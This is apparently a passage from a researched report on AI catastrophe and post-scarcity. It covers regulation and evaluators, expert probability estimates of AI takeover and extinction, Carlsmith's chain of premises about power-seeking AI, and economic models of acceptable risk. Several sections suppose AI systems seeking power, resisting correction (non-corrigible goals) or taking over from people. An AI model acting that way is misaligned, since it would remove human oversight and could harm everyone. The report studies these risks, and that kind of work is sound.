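The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). But keeping a product out of Europe doesn't stop its developer from using it in California. The law also exempts research, and some lawyers think this means it doesn't cover accidents during testing.

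Evaluators who work inside the companies can see what happens before a release. Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and OpenAI has agreements with four outside groups. These arrangements have produced information that the public wouldn't otherwise have. In an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw the private version of that document and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but think the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

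However, the companies decide what evaluators may look at, and evaluators rely on others to act on their warnings. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is good evidence that a leading developer will accept some commercial cost for safety. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do the same with a model that could give it a decisive lead. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release also doesn't by itself prevent a company from using the model internally.

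Any rule that takes effect at a certain level of capability needs a reliable way to measure that capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### A pause or a treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the leading companies carried on. By 2026 some of those companies' leaders were asking for a way to slow down. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, reproduces in his newsletter a statement asking the US government to support international tools to "deliberately pace the frontier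 of automated AI development". Its signatories include Amodei and chief scientists or founders from Google and OpenAI.

Those tools don't exist yet. In another issue, Clark agrees with researchers who argue that society currently couldn't stop the creation of superintelligence even if it wanted to. The researchers want governments to start tracking AI chips across borders soon and to develop controls built into the hardware. Controlling chips makes sense because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide.

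Better training methods would gradually weaken a limit on chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take around 400 in five years, which somebody could hide in an ordinary office building. A treaty would therefore have to tighten its limits every year. The limits might also slow this trend, since researchers need a great deal of computing to find better methods.

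Critics also object that a pause that binds only careful developers gives the lead to careless ones. If chip production continued during the pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended. The authority that enforced a worldwide ban might itself become the kind of power people were trying to prevent. During the delay, people might also die whom better medicine could have saved. Clark describes several possible American strategies. One, called Acceleration, is based on the view that restraining AI is more dangerous than developing it and that competition to make AI useful will also make it safe. Under another, called Deterrence, the United States would stop its own work above a certain level and destroy foreign projects if necessary. Enforcing that against a nuclear power could cause the catastrophe the strategy was meant to prevent.

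Arms control offers mixed precedents. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after their invention, and inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have helped keep the number low. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. An AI treaty that relied on promises would probably fail in the same way. Inspections would give it a better chance, particularly if it let countries keep using the AI they already had and limited only the next and most dangerous systems. A government that doubts it will ever want a pause has good reason to pay for chip tracking now, because it can't set up the tracking in the middle of an emergency.

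| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | Brings both endpoints closer; favours catastrophe unless safety work speeds up as much | Good that some speed-up exists; weak on its size and on how long it will last |
| Slow adoption across the economy | Delays abundance; leaves time to fix failures in products, but less to fix those inside AI companies | Strong for past technologies; uncertain for AI |
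| Many developers in a close race | Favours catastrophe | Simple models and plausible incentives |
| One dominant developer | Lowers the risk from racing; raises the risk of permanent dictatorship | Mostly theory |
| Credible promise to share the gains | Favours post-scarcity and weakens the race | Theory; nobody has tried it at this scale |
| Protective technologies first | Favours post-scarcity | Sound reasoning; few measurements |
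| Faster growth in general | Lowers total risk if danger comes from time spent at each stage; raises it if haste makes each step much more dangerous | Theory |
| Disclosure laws and embedded evaluators | Slightly reduce the risk of catastrophe | A few useful disclosures; the laws are very new |
| Treaty with inspections | Reduces racing; delays abundance and gives power to the enforcer | Mixed record for weapons; untested for AI |

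## How likely do experts think each endpoint is?

Neither endpoint has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases, and the available figures are personal judgements. For catastrophe, the estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but people are also answering different questions. They may mean extinction or takeover, within three years or by 2100, with or without new rules for developers.

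### What the newest surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, along with "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

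| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10 per cent could be too high as an estimate of existential risk, because humanity could recover from this event, or too low, because it excludes a bloodless takeover.

Combining the two rows into one forecast would require the probability of rapid progress, which the panel hasn't given. An earlier survey asked what share of panellists would eventually say that the rapid scenario matched reality best, and the average answer was 23 per cent. This is different from a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute first reported the figure as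 the chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected (comment on *Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

Recent surveys of AI researchers have measured attitudes more than probabilities. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most and concluded, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that existential threats are not the main worry for most of them. Yet *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These results are compatible, since a researcher could worry most about misinformation, put extinction at 5 per cent, and want a slowdown for both reasons.

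The best-known probabilities come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In it, 1,321 respondents answered a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers. When the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend an event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most, so the result depends heavily on who is asked.

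Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are less alarmed. In March 2026, their mean estimate of the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to an updated version of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

### Forecasts of good outcomes

Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the institute asked its panel about AI's potential benefits. The median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and 85 if it progresses slowly. According to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, most groups of forecasters expect hardly any change in life satisfaction. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and they expect it to be about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040 however fast AI advances.

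None of the questions described post-scarcity, but the answers about disease are relevant to it. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, although medicines exist for all three. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expects them to kill 500,000 people in 2050. Many panellists blamed poverty and weak health systems more than a lack of new treatments. That many deaths would mean that some people's material needs were still unmet, so the median expert apparently doesn't expect post-scarcity by 2050.

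Hardly anyone has forecast universal provision directly, so its likelihood has to be inferred from answers to other questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked about the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Grace's surveys came closer by asking researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes. In 2022 the median was 10 per cent for "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) and 5 per cent for "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). But flourishing could grow rapidly while many people still had to work for a living.

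Catastrophe is easier to turn into a survey question than post-scarcity, since deaths can be counted. But a question about post-scarcity could be nearly as precise. It could ask whether, by 2075, at least 99 per cent of people will have everything on the decent-living list and fewer than one adult in ten will work because they need the money. Nobody has asked this yet, and the chance of abundance can't be inferred from the chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance, the other 90 per cent includes slow growth, rentism and comfortable dictatorship as well as abundance.

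### Named judgements from 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that anyone who tried to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as a single person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at about 10% next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

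Two months earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written on X that AI could kill all humans, putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists estimates by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Who | Event | Deadline | Assumption | Probability |
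|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Takeover | One year | None reported | About 10% |
| Christiano | Takeover | Three years | AI companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | Above 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

If Christiano's two figures rest on the same assumptions, they imply a risk of about 25 per cent in each of the second and third years, which would mean he expects the danger to rise quickly. Christiano also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Together with the 10 per cent figure, this suggests he thinks such an AI would have roughly a three-in-ten chance of taking over by the end of that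 year.

People often lose details like these when they repeat the numbers. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific although no data support it, and also changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030". *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Christiano at 46 per cent in a list headed by a survey result about extinction. But in 2023 he gave 46 per cent for humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22 per cent for an AI takeover, and 20 per cent for most people dying within those ten years.

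The estimate also depends on what people do about the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed. In the paper's model, a common rule for all developers cuts this to 5.8 per cent. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the rule cuts it to 3.8 per cent. The size of the drop comes from the model's assumptions, but anyone who gives a single number without saying what governments will do leaves out a great deal.

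Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has put the risk below 0.01 per cent. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasons from a podcast interview. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, leaving time to make it safe. He also expects people's own AI assistants to block attacks by other AI systems, as spam filters block junk mail, and breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

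These are good reasons for a low estimate, though not for one as low as 1 in 10,000. To bring the risk that low, two independent safeguards would each have to fail less than 1 per cent of the time. But safeguards that rely on similarly trained AI may not be independent.

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9 per cent, is just as overconfident. He argues that permanent control would require enormously complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug. But most bugs kill nobody, and his conclusion follows only if at least one is fatal.

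### Building a number from premises

In his report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks such as hacking or research | 65% | 65% |
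| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build a flawed version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems do seek power, causing over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
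| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith made these estimates in 2021, and a year later he raised his total to more than 10 per cent. Small changes to the estimates have a large effect on the total because they are multiplied together. Adding 10 percentage points to each of the first five raises the total to 12 per cent, almost seven times the 1.8 per cent that results from subtracting 10 points from each. Few people could say with confidence whether the third premise deserves 40 per cent or 50.

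Part of the list is also out of date. Companies now compete to build AI agents, and those agents can already hack real organisations and do original mathematics. If the first two premises are now certain and the others keep their original probabilities, the combined probability is about 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky argues that long chains like this produce estimates that are too low, an error he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about an even chance at each, or roughly 2 per cent overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who clears the first three hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the fourth should rise. People also hesitate to call any step nearly certain, which can lower the total a lot, since six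 steps at 80 per cent multiply to 26 per cent and six at 95 per cent multiply to 74 per cent. A chain also covers only one route, so Carlsmith's total leaves out gradual disempowerment by AI systems that follow instructions.

Sceptics argue, conversely, that the third, fourth and fifth of the six premises all depend on the idea that capable AI will pursue goals persistently and find power useful for them. If Thorstad is right that an AI could find power useful yet want far less of it than it would take to disempower humanity, all three premises become less likely.

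Somebody might think advanced AI is equally likely to be a relentless optimiser or a "hot mess", and give those three premises 75, 90 and 70 per cent in the first case and 5, 40 and 10 per cent in the second. The averages are Carlsmith's 40, 65 and 40 per cent, so multiplying them together with his other premises gives his 5.1 per cent. But doing the multiplication separately for each case gives 23 per cent for the optimiser and 0.1 per cent for the hot mess, which average to about 12 per cent. Careful conditional estimates would give the correct total, but a single figure would still not show that nearly all the risk depends on the disputed assumption that AI will be a relentless optimiser.

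### Why experts disagree

One explanation for the disagreement is that some experts don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Opinion fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

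Ignorance may cause complacency or result from it, since people who find the worry silly have no reason to read about it. A Forecasting Research Institute study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk suggests that knowing the arguments is not enough to produce agreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. At the end, the concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

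Their views were much closer over the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing extinction, near-extinction or a severe fall in human wellbeing in that period at about 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at about 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such an outcome might happen. The thousand-year figures matter more for a question about endpoints, though nobody has practice at forecasting that far ahead.

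Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026, and found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared the reasoning behind each optimistic conclusion with the reasoning behind each pessimistic one to find exactly where the arguments diverge. About 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements concerned what causes what, 26 per cent were about predictions, 19 per cent about present facts and 11 per cent about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually and whether people could recover from a failure.

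Podcast guests aren't a random sample, and what they say in public may not be what convinced them. But the result is encouraging, since evidence can settle a dispute about causes more easily than a dispute about values. Some of that evidence already exists. One of the optimists' most common arguments, that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, was easier to believe in 2018 than it is now.

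### What interest rates suggest

Financial markets offer a different kind of evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that both extremes should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Someone who expects to be very rich soon has little reason to save, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If fewer people save and more want to borrow, borrowers have to pay more. In a simple version,

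r = ρ + m + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly risk that everyone dies, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 per cent, no risk of extinction, growth of 2 per cent and θ equal to 1, the rate is 3 per cent. If people expected growth of 15 per cent, it would be 16.

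Long-term real rates were low in early 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades. This test is much better at detecting belief in a large, imminent risk than in a smaller one spread over more years. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over ten years would add about 1 percentage point to the rate. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose by roughly that much between early 2023 and 2025, and ordinary causes such as government borrowing could explain it. A 50 per cent chance over three years of a takeover that made savings worthless would add more than 20 points. No major bond market has shown a rise close to that size, so investors as a group don't share Christiano's view.

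One objection is that fear of AI could make people save more. A worker who expects machines to push wages towards zero has a strong reason to buy shares now, and that would lower interest rates. If only a few people expect to get rich, most savers also have no expected windfall that would lead them to save less. Betting on extinction is also difficult, because no one would be alive to pay the winner. Someone who expects extinction can borrow and spend now, but banks limit how much they lend.

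Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or thought both extinction and a post-scarcity economy less likely. That would be a strange response to better AI, so worried people saving more may be a better explanation.

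Even if we knew exactly what investors believed, they could still be wrong. American shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency. Interest rates have not jumped, which is a reason to doubt the most extreme short-term forecasts, but this is little evidence for or against a risk of 10 or 20 per cent spread over several decades.

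### How much weight the figures can bear

In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 0.38 per cent chance and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent, as Digital Watch reports in *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, so their records so far don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

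Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Experts may be underestimating progress again. In spring 2026 the institute's expert panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability, but *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. People who keep underestimating the speed of progress should probably give more weight to the rapid row of the catastrophe forecast, where the risk is about five times as high. The panel also answered before the attack on Hugging Face, though it's hard to say how much that would have changed their minds.

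Survey answers can depend more on how a question is worded than on what respondents know. In an experiment by the institute, members of the public gave a median of 5 per cent for human extinction from any cause by 2100 when asked for a percentage. When the question gave examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds, the median was one in 15 million. Wording probably affects experts' answers less, but those answers aren't necessarily careful. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he doubted most people who answer such surveys perform "a careful risk analysis".

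The figures are still good enough to show that alarmists are not the only people who take catastrophe seriously. The median expert on the institute's panel gives a 5 per cent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid, and most of the same experts expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. But no survey or model is precise enough to tell a 5 per cent risk from a 30 per cent one. Choosing between those numbers requires judging the disputed premises, especially whether training leaves capable AI with persistent goals of its own and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

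## How much risk of catastrophe is abundance worth?

Two governments could agree that transformative AI carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to build it, because only one might think abundance is worth that risk. Their choices affect whether abundance or catastrophe follows. A developer who will launch at a 30 per cent risk makes catastrophe 15 times as likely as one who waits until the risk has fallen to 2 per cent, even if both use the same methods.

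Estimates of the largest risk worth taking range from about seven in a million to 97 per cent, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what is valuable.

### Wealth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent for each year that people run it, but carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction each year. When people switch it off, they keep their wealth and face no further risk. After T years,

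consumption = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

where c₀ is consumption per person at the start, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. People have to decide when to stop.

The answer depends on the value of a year of life. In the United States, a typical estimate is about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Suppose that running the AI for another year raises people's consumption by 10 per cent in every later year, but brings a 1 per cent chance of losing those years. For each later year, the expected loss is then 0.06 of a year's consumption and the gain is 0.1, so people should keep running it. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the proportional gain in consumption from another year of AI and δ is the chance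 of catastrophe in that year. With these numbers, g/δ is ten.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption is equally valuable. People have to become 55 times as rich before a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, so they should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 per cent.

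Jones made up the yearly risk to illustrate the trade-off. If it were 2 per cent, the expected loss from the first year would be 0.12 of a year's consumption, which is more than the gain, and nobody should switch the machine on at either level of risk aversion.

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

At a risk aversion of 2, there is a ceiling on how good wealth can make a life. In Jones's model, the value of a year is then

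u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average, and being dead counts as 0. An average American is already at 6, and infinite wealth would only raise this to 7. After allowing for mortality and a slight preference for the present, ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would provide half of that gain anyway. The AI therefore adds half a point out of seven, so even infinite wealth tomorrow is worth at most a 7 per cent risk of extinction.

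Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility when the gains are extreme. At a risk aversion of 1.4, the largest risk worth taking for infinite wealth is 21 per cent. Economists estimate risk aversion from people's choices about ordinary sums of money, so their estimates are weak evidence about a 55-fold rise in income.

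### What longer lives change

AI might also cure diseases. If it halved the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, life expectancy in Jones's model would double from 100 to 200 years. At a risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 per cent, the largest risk worth taking would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. The rise is so large because an extra century of life can be worth nearly as much as the first, whereas extra wealth adds little to a life that is already comfortable.

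If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to future generations pushes the tolerable risk towards zero, because extinction would prevent all later lives while wealth would improve each one only a little. Giving future generations more weight raises the tolerable risk if AI doubles everyone's lifespan and the same number of people are born each year. The total amount of human life would then double, which on this reasoning is worth a risk of up to 50 per cent.

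The 50 per cent figure is based on the assumption that people who turn down the gamble will never find another way to live longer. If waiting 50 years would bring the same medicine with little risk, later generations would get it anyway, and gambling now would help only the people who would otherwise die during the wait.

### A tree of possible futures

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner arrange the futures as a tree with four branching points. Their formula is

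p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a given period, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over, p₃ is the chance that an AI in charge is misaligned from the start, and p₄ is the chance that an AI with good initial goals isn't corrigible. The last possibility counts as doom because people will learn new things about the world and about their own needs, and an AI that can't revise its goals will sooner or later pursue the wrong ones.

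If the four probabilities were 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the tree would look like this:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 − 0.8 | 20% |
| Transformative AI, no takeover | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
| Takeover by an AI misaligned from the start | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 12% |
| Takeover by an aligned AI that isn't corrigible | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 5.6% |
| Takeover by an aligned, corrigible AI ("cornucopia") | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 22.4% |

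The total probability of doom is 17.6 per cent. Halving the chance of a takeover would halve the probabilities of both doom and cornucopia. Halving the chance of misalignment would cut doom to 12.8 per cent and raise cornucopia to 27.2 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways in which an AI in charge could fail. It might not care about people at all. Its goal might be a proxy that leaves out something they need, such as oxygen, and strong optimisation can drive whatever is left out to its lowest possible level. The goal might instead include something lethal, such as an irresistible new drug. The AI might let a side effect of growth build up because nobody knew of the danger when its goals became fixed. Or it might stop working and leave people unable to run the machines that feed them. Several of these could happen long after the takeover, so decades of prosperity wouldn't prove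 that the AI was safe.

### Seven in a million

Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much risk of immediate extinction people should accept for growth of 30 per cent a year instead of 1.75 per cent. If people discount the future by 1 per cent a year, the acceptable risk is 69 per cent with logarithmic utility and about seven in a million with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2.

The second figure is so low mainly because the model assumes that people start out very rich. Its results imply that they initially consume about 47,000 times bare subsistence. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would then cost 85 cents a year, and one year of life would be worth nearly $2 billion. With Jones's value for a year of life, the same formula gives a tolerable risk of 4.8 per cent, close to his own result.

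Their estimate of what people should pay for safety holds up better. With logarithmic utility, a 3 per cent discount rate and growth of 30 per cent, people should be willing to give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year for ever to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to 80 per cent. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because in an economy growing that fast, someone who gives up seven-eighths of their consumption is only seven or eight years behind where they would otherwise have been. By comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

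### Does explosive growth require a takeover?

Cornucopia appears in the tree only after an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner argue that decision-making is one of the tasks an economy depends on. If people keep making the important decisions in companies, governments and armies, they become a bottleneck, so explosive growth would require AI to make those decisions too. Anyone who kept people in charge would lose to rivals who didn't. If this is right, people can't have both the fastest growth and control over it.

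But people can delegate decisions and keep the power to take them back, as shareholders do with managers. Suppose an automated economy grows by 30 per cent a year, and a parliament stops all new investment for one month a year while it reviews what the machines are doing. Growth falls to about 27 per cent, which is still explosive. The review needn't take longer as the economy grows, provided parliament sets goals and limits rather than trying to approve every project.

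This arrangement has two weaknesses. Members of parliament would have to understand what they were reviewing, which would become harder as the technology advanced. And a rival country that started level but skipped the review would have an economy nearly twice as large after 30 years. So growth and control conflict to some extent, and competition makes the conflict worse, but it is not the strict choice that the tree implies.

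Post-scarcity doesn't require explosive growth. At 5 per cent growth a year, world output would increase tenfold in 47 years, and a 5 per cent levy on it could then support everyone. People could automate farms, factories and hospitals while still making government decisions themselves, slowly. The largest branch of the example tree, transformative AI without a takeover, could therefore also lead to post-scarcity if people shared the output.

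### Risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive is going to die, and about 170,000 people do so every day. An average person has around 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and gave everybody the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching now then gives people a longer life on average than never launching if

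(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true when x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He also deliberately considers only people who already exist.

People don't have to choose between now and never, since they could wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the wait that maximises average lifespan is

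t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
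|---|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately | 50% |
| 5% | After 9 years | 32% |
| 20% | After 7 years | 10% |
| 50% | After 4 years | 3% |

Each year's fall is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 5 per cent fall takes the risk from 50 to 47.5 per cent in the first year. Once the risk reaches 32 per cent, another year of research would cut it by only 1.6 percentage points. During that year, 2.5 per cent of people would die and lose a 68 per cent chance of a very long life, a loss slightly larger than the gain from the research. Waiting is therefore pointless if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

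The 2.5 per cent annual death rate is too high for modelling a short wait. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives people an average of 40 more years, but most people now alive are far from old age, and the 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. At that lower rate, with the risk falling by 5 per cent a year, the best wait would be about 28 years and the risk at launch about 12 per cent. The best wait should lie between 9 and 28 years, because today's population would die faster as it aged. Even on Bostrom's own terms, the case for waiting is stronger than his simple model suggests.

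In a more elaborate model, he assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. He concludes that developers should reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Pausing would be difficult because a developer's lead over its rivals would be most valuable at that point.

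### Who is missing from the calculation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to leaving out future people, especially since Bostrom's earlier work helped make their welfare central to the subject. Including them changes the answer a great deal. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls each year by 5 per cent of its current level, the best time to launch is after about 64 years, when the risk is just under 2 per cent.

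People alive today may also care about what happens after they die. In the nine-year example, average remaining life is about 774 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for later generations, they would wait 22 years, which would halve the risk at launch to 16 per cent.

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would think it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. People who are dying might answer differently, and Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. A majority vote could therefore let the young and healthy choose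 a delay that other people would not survive.

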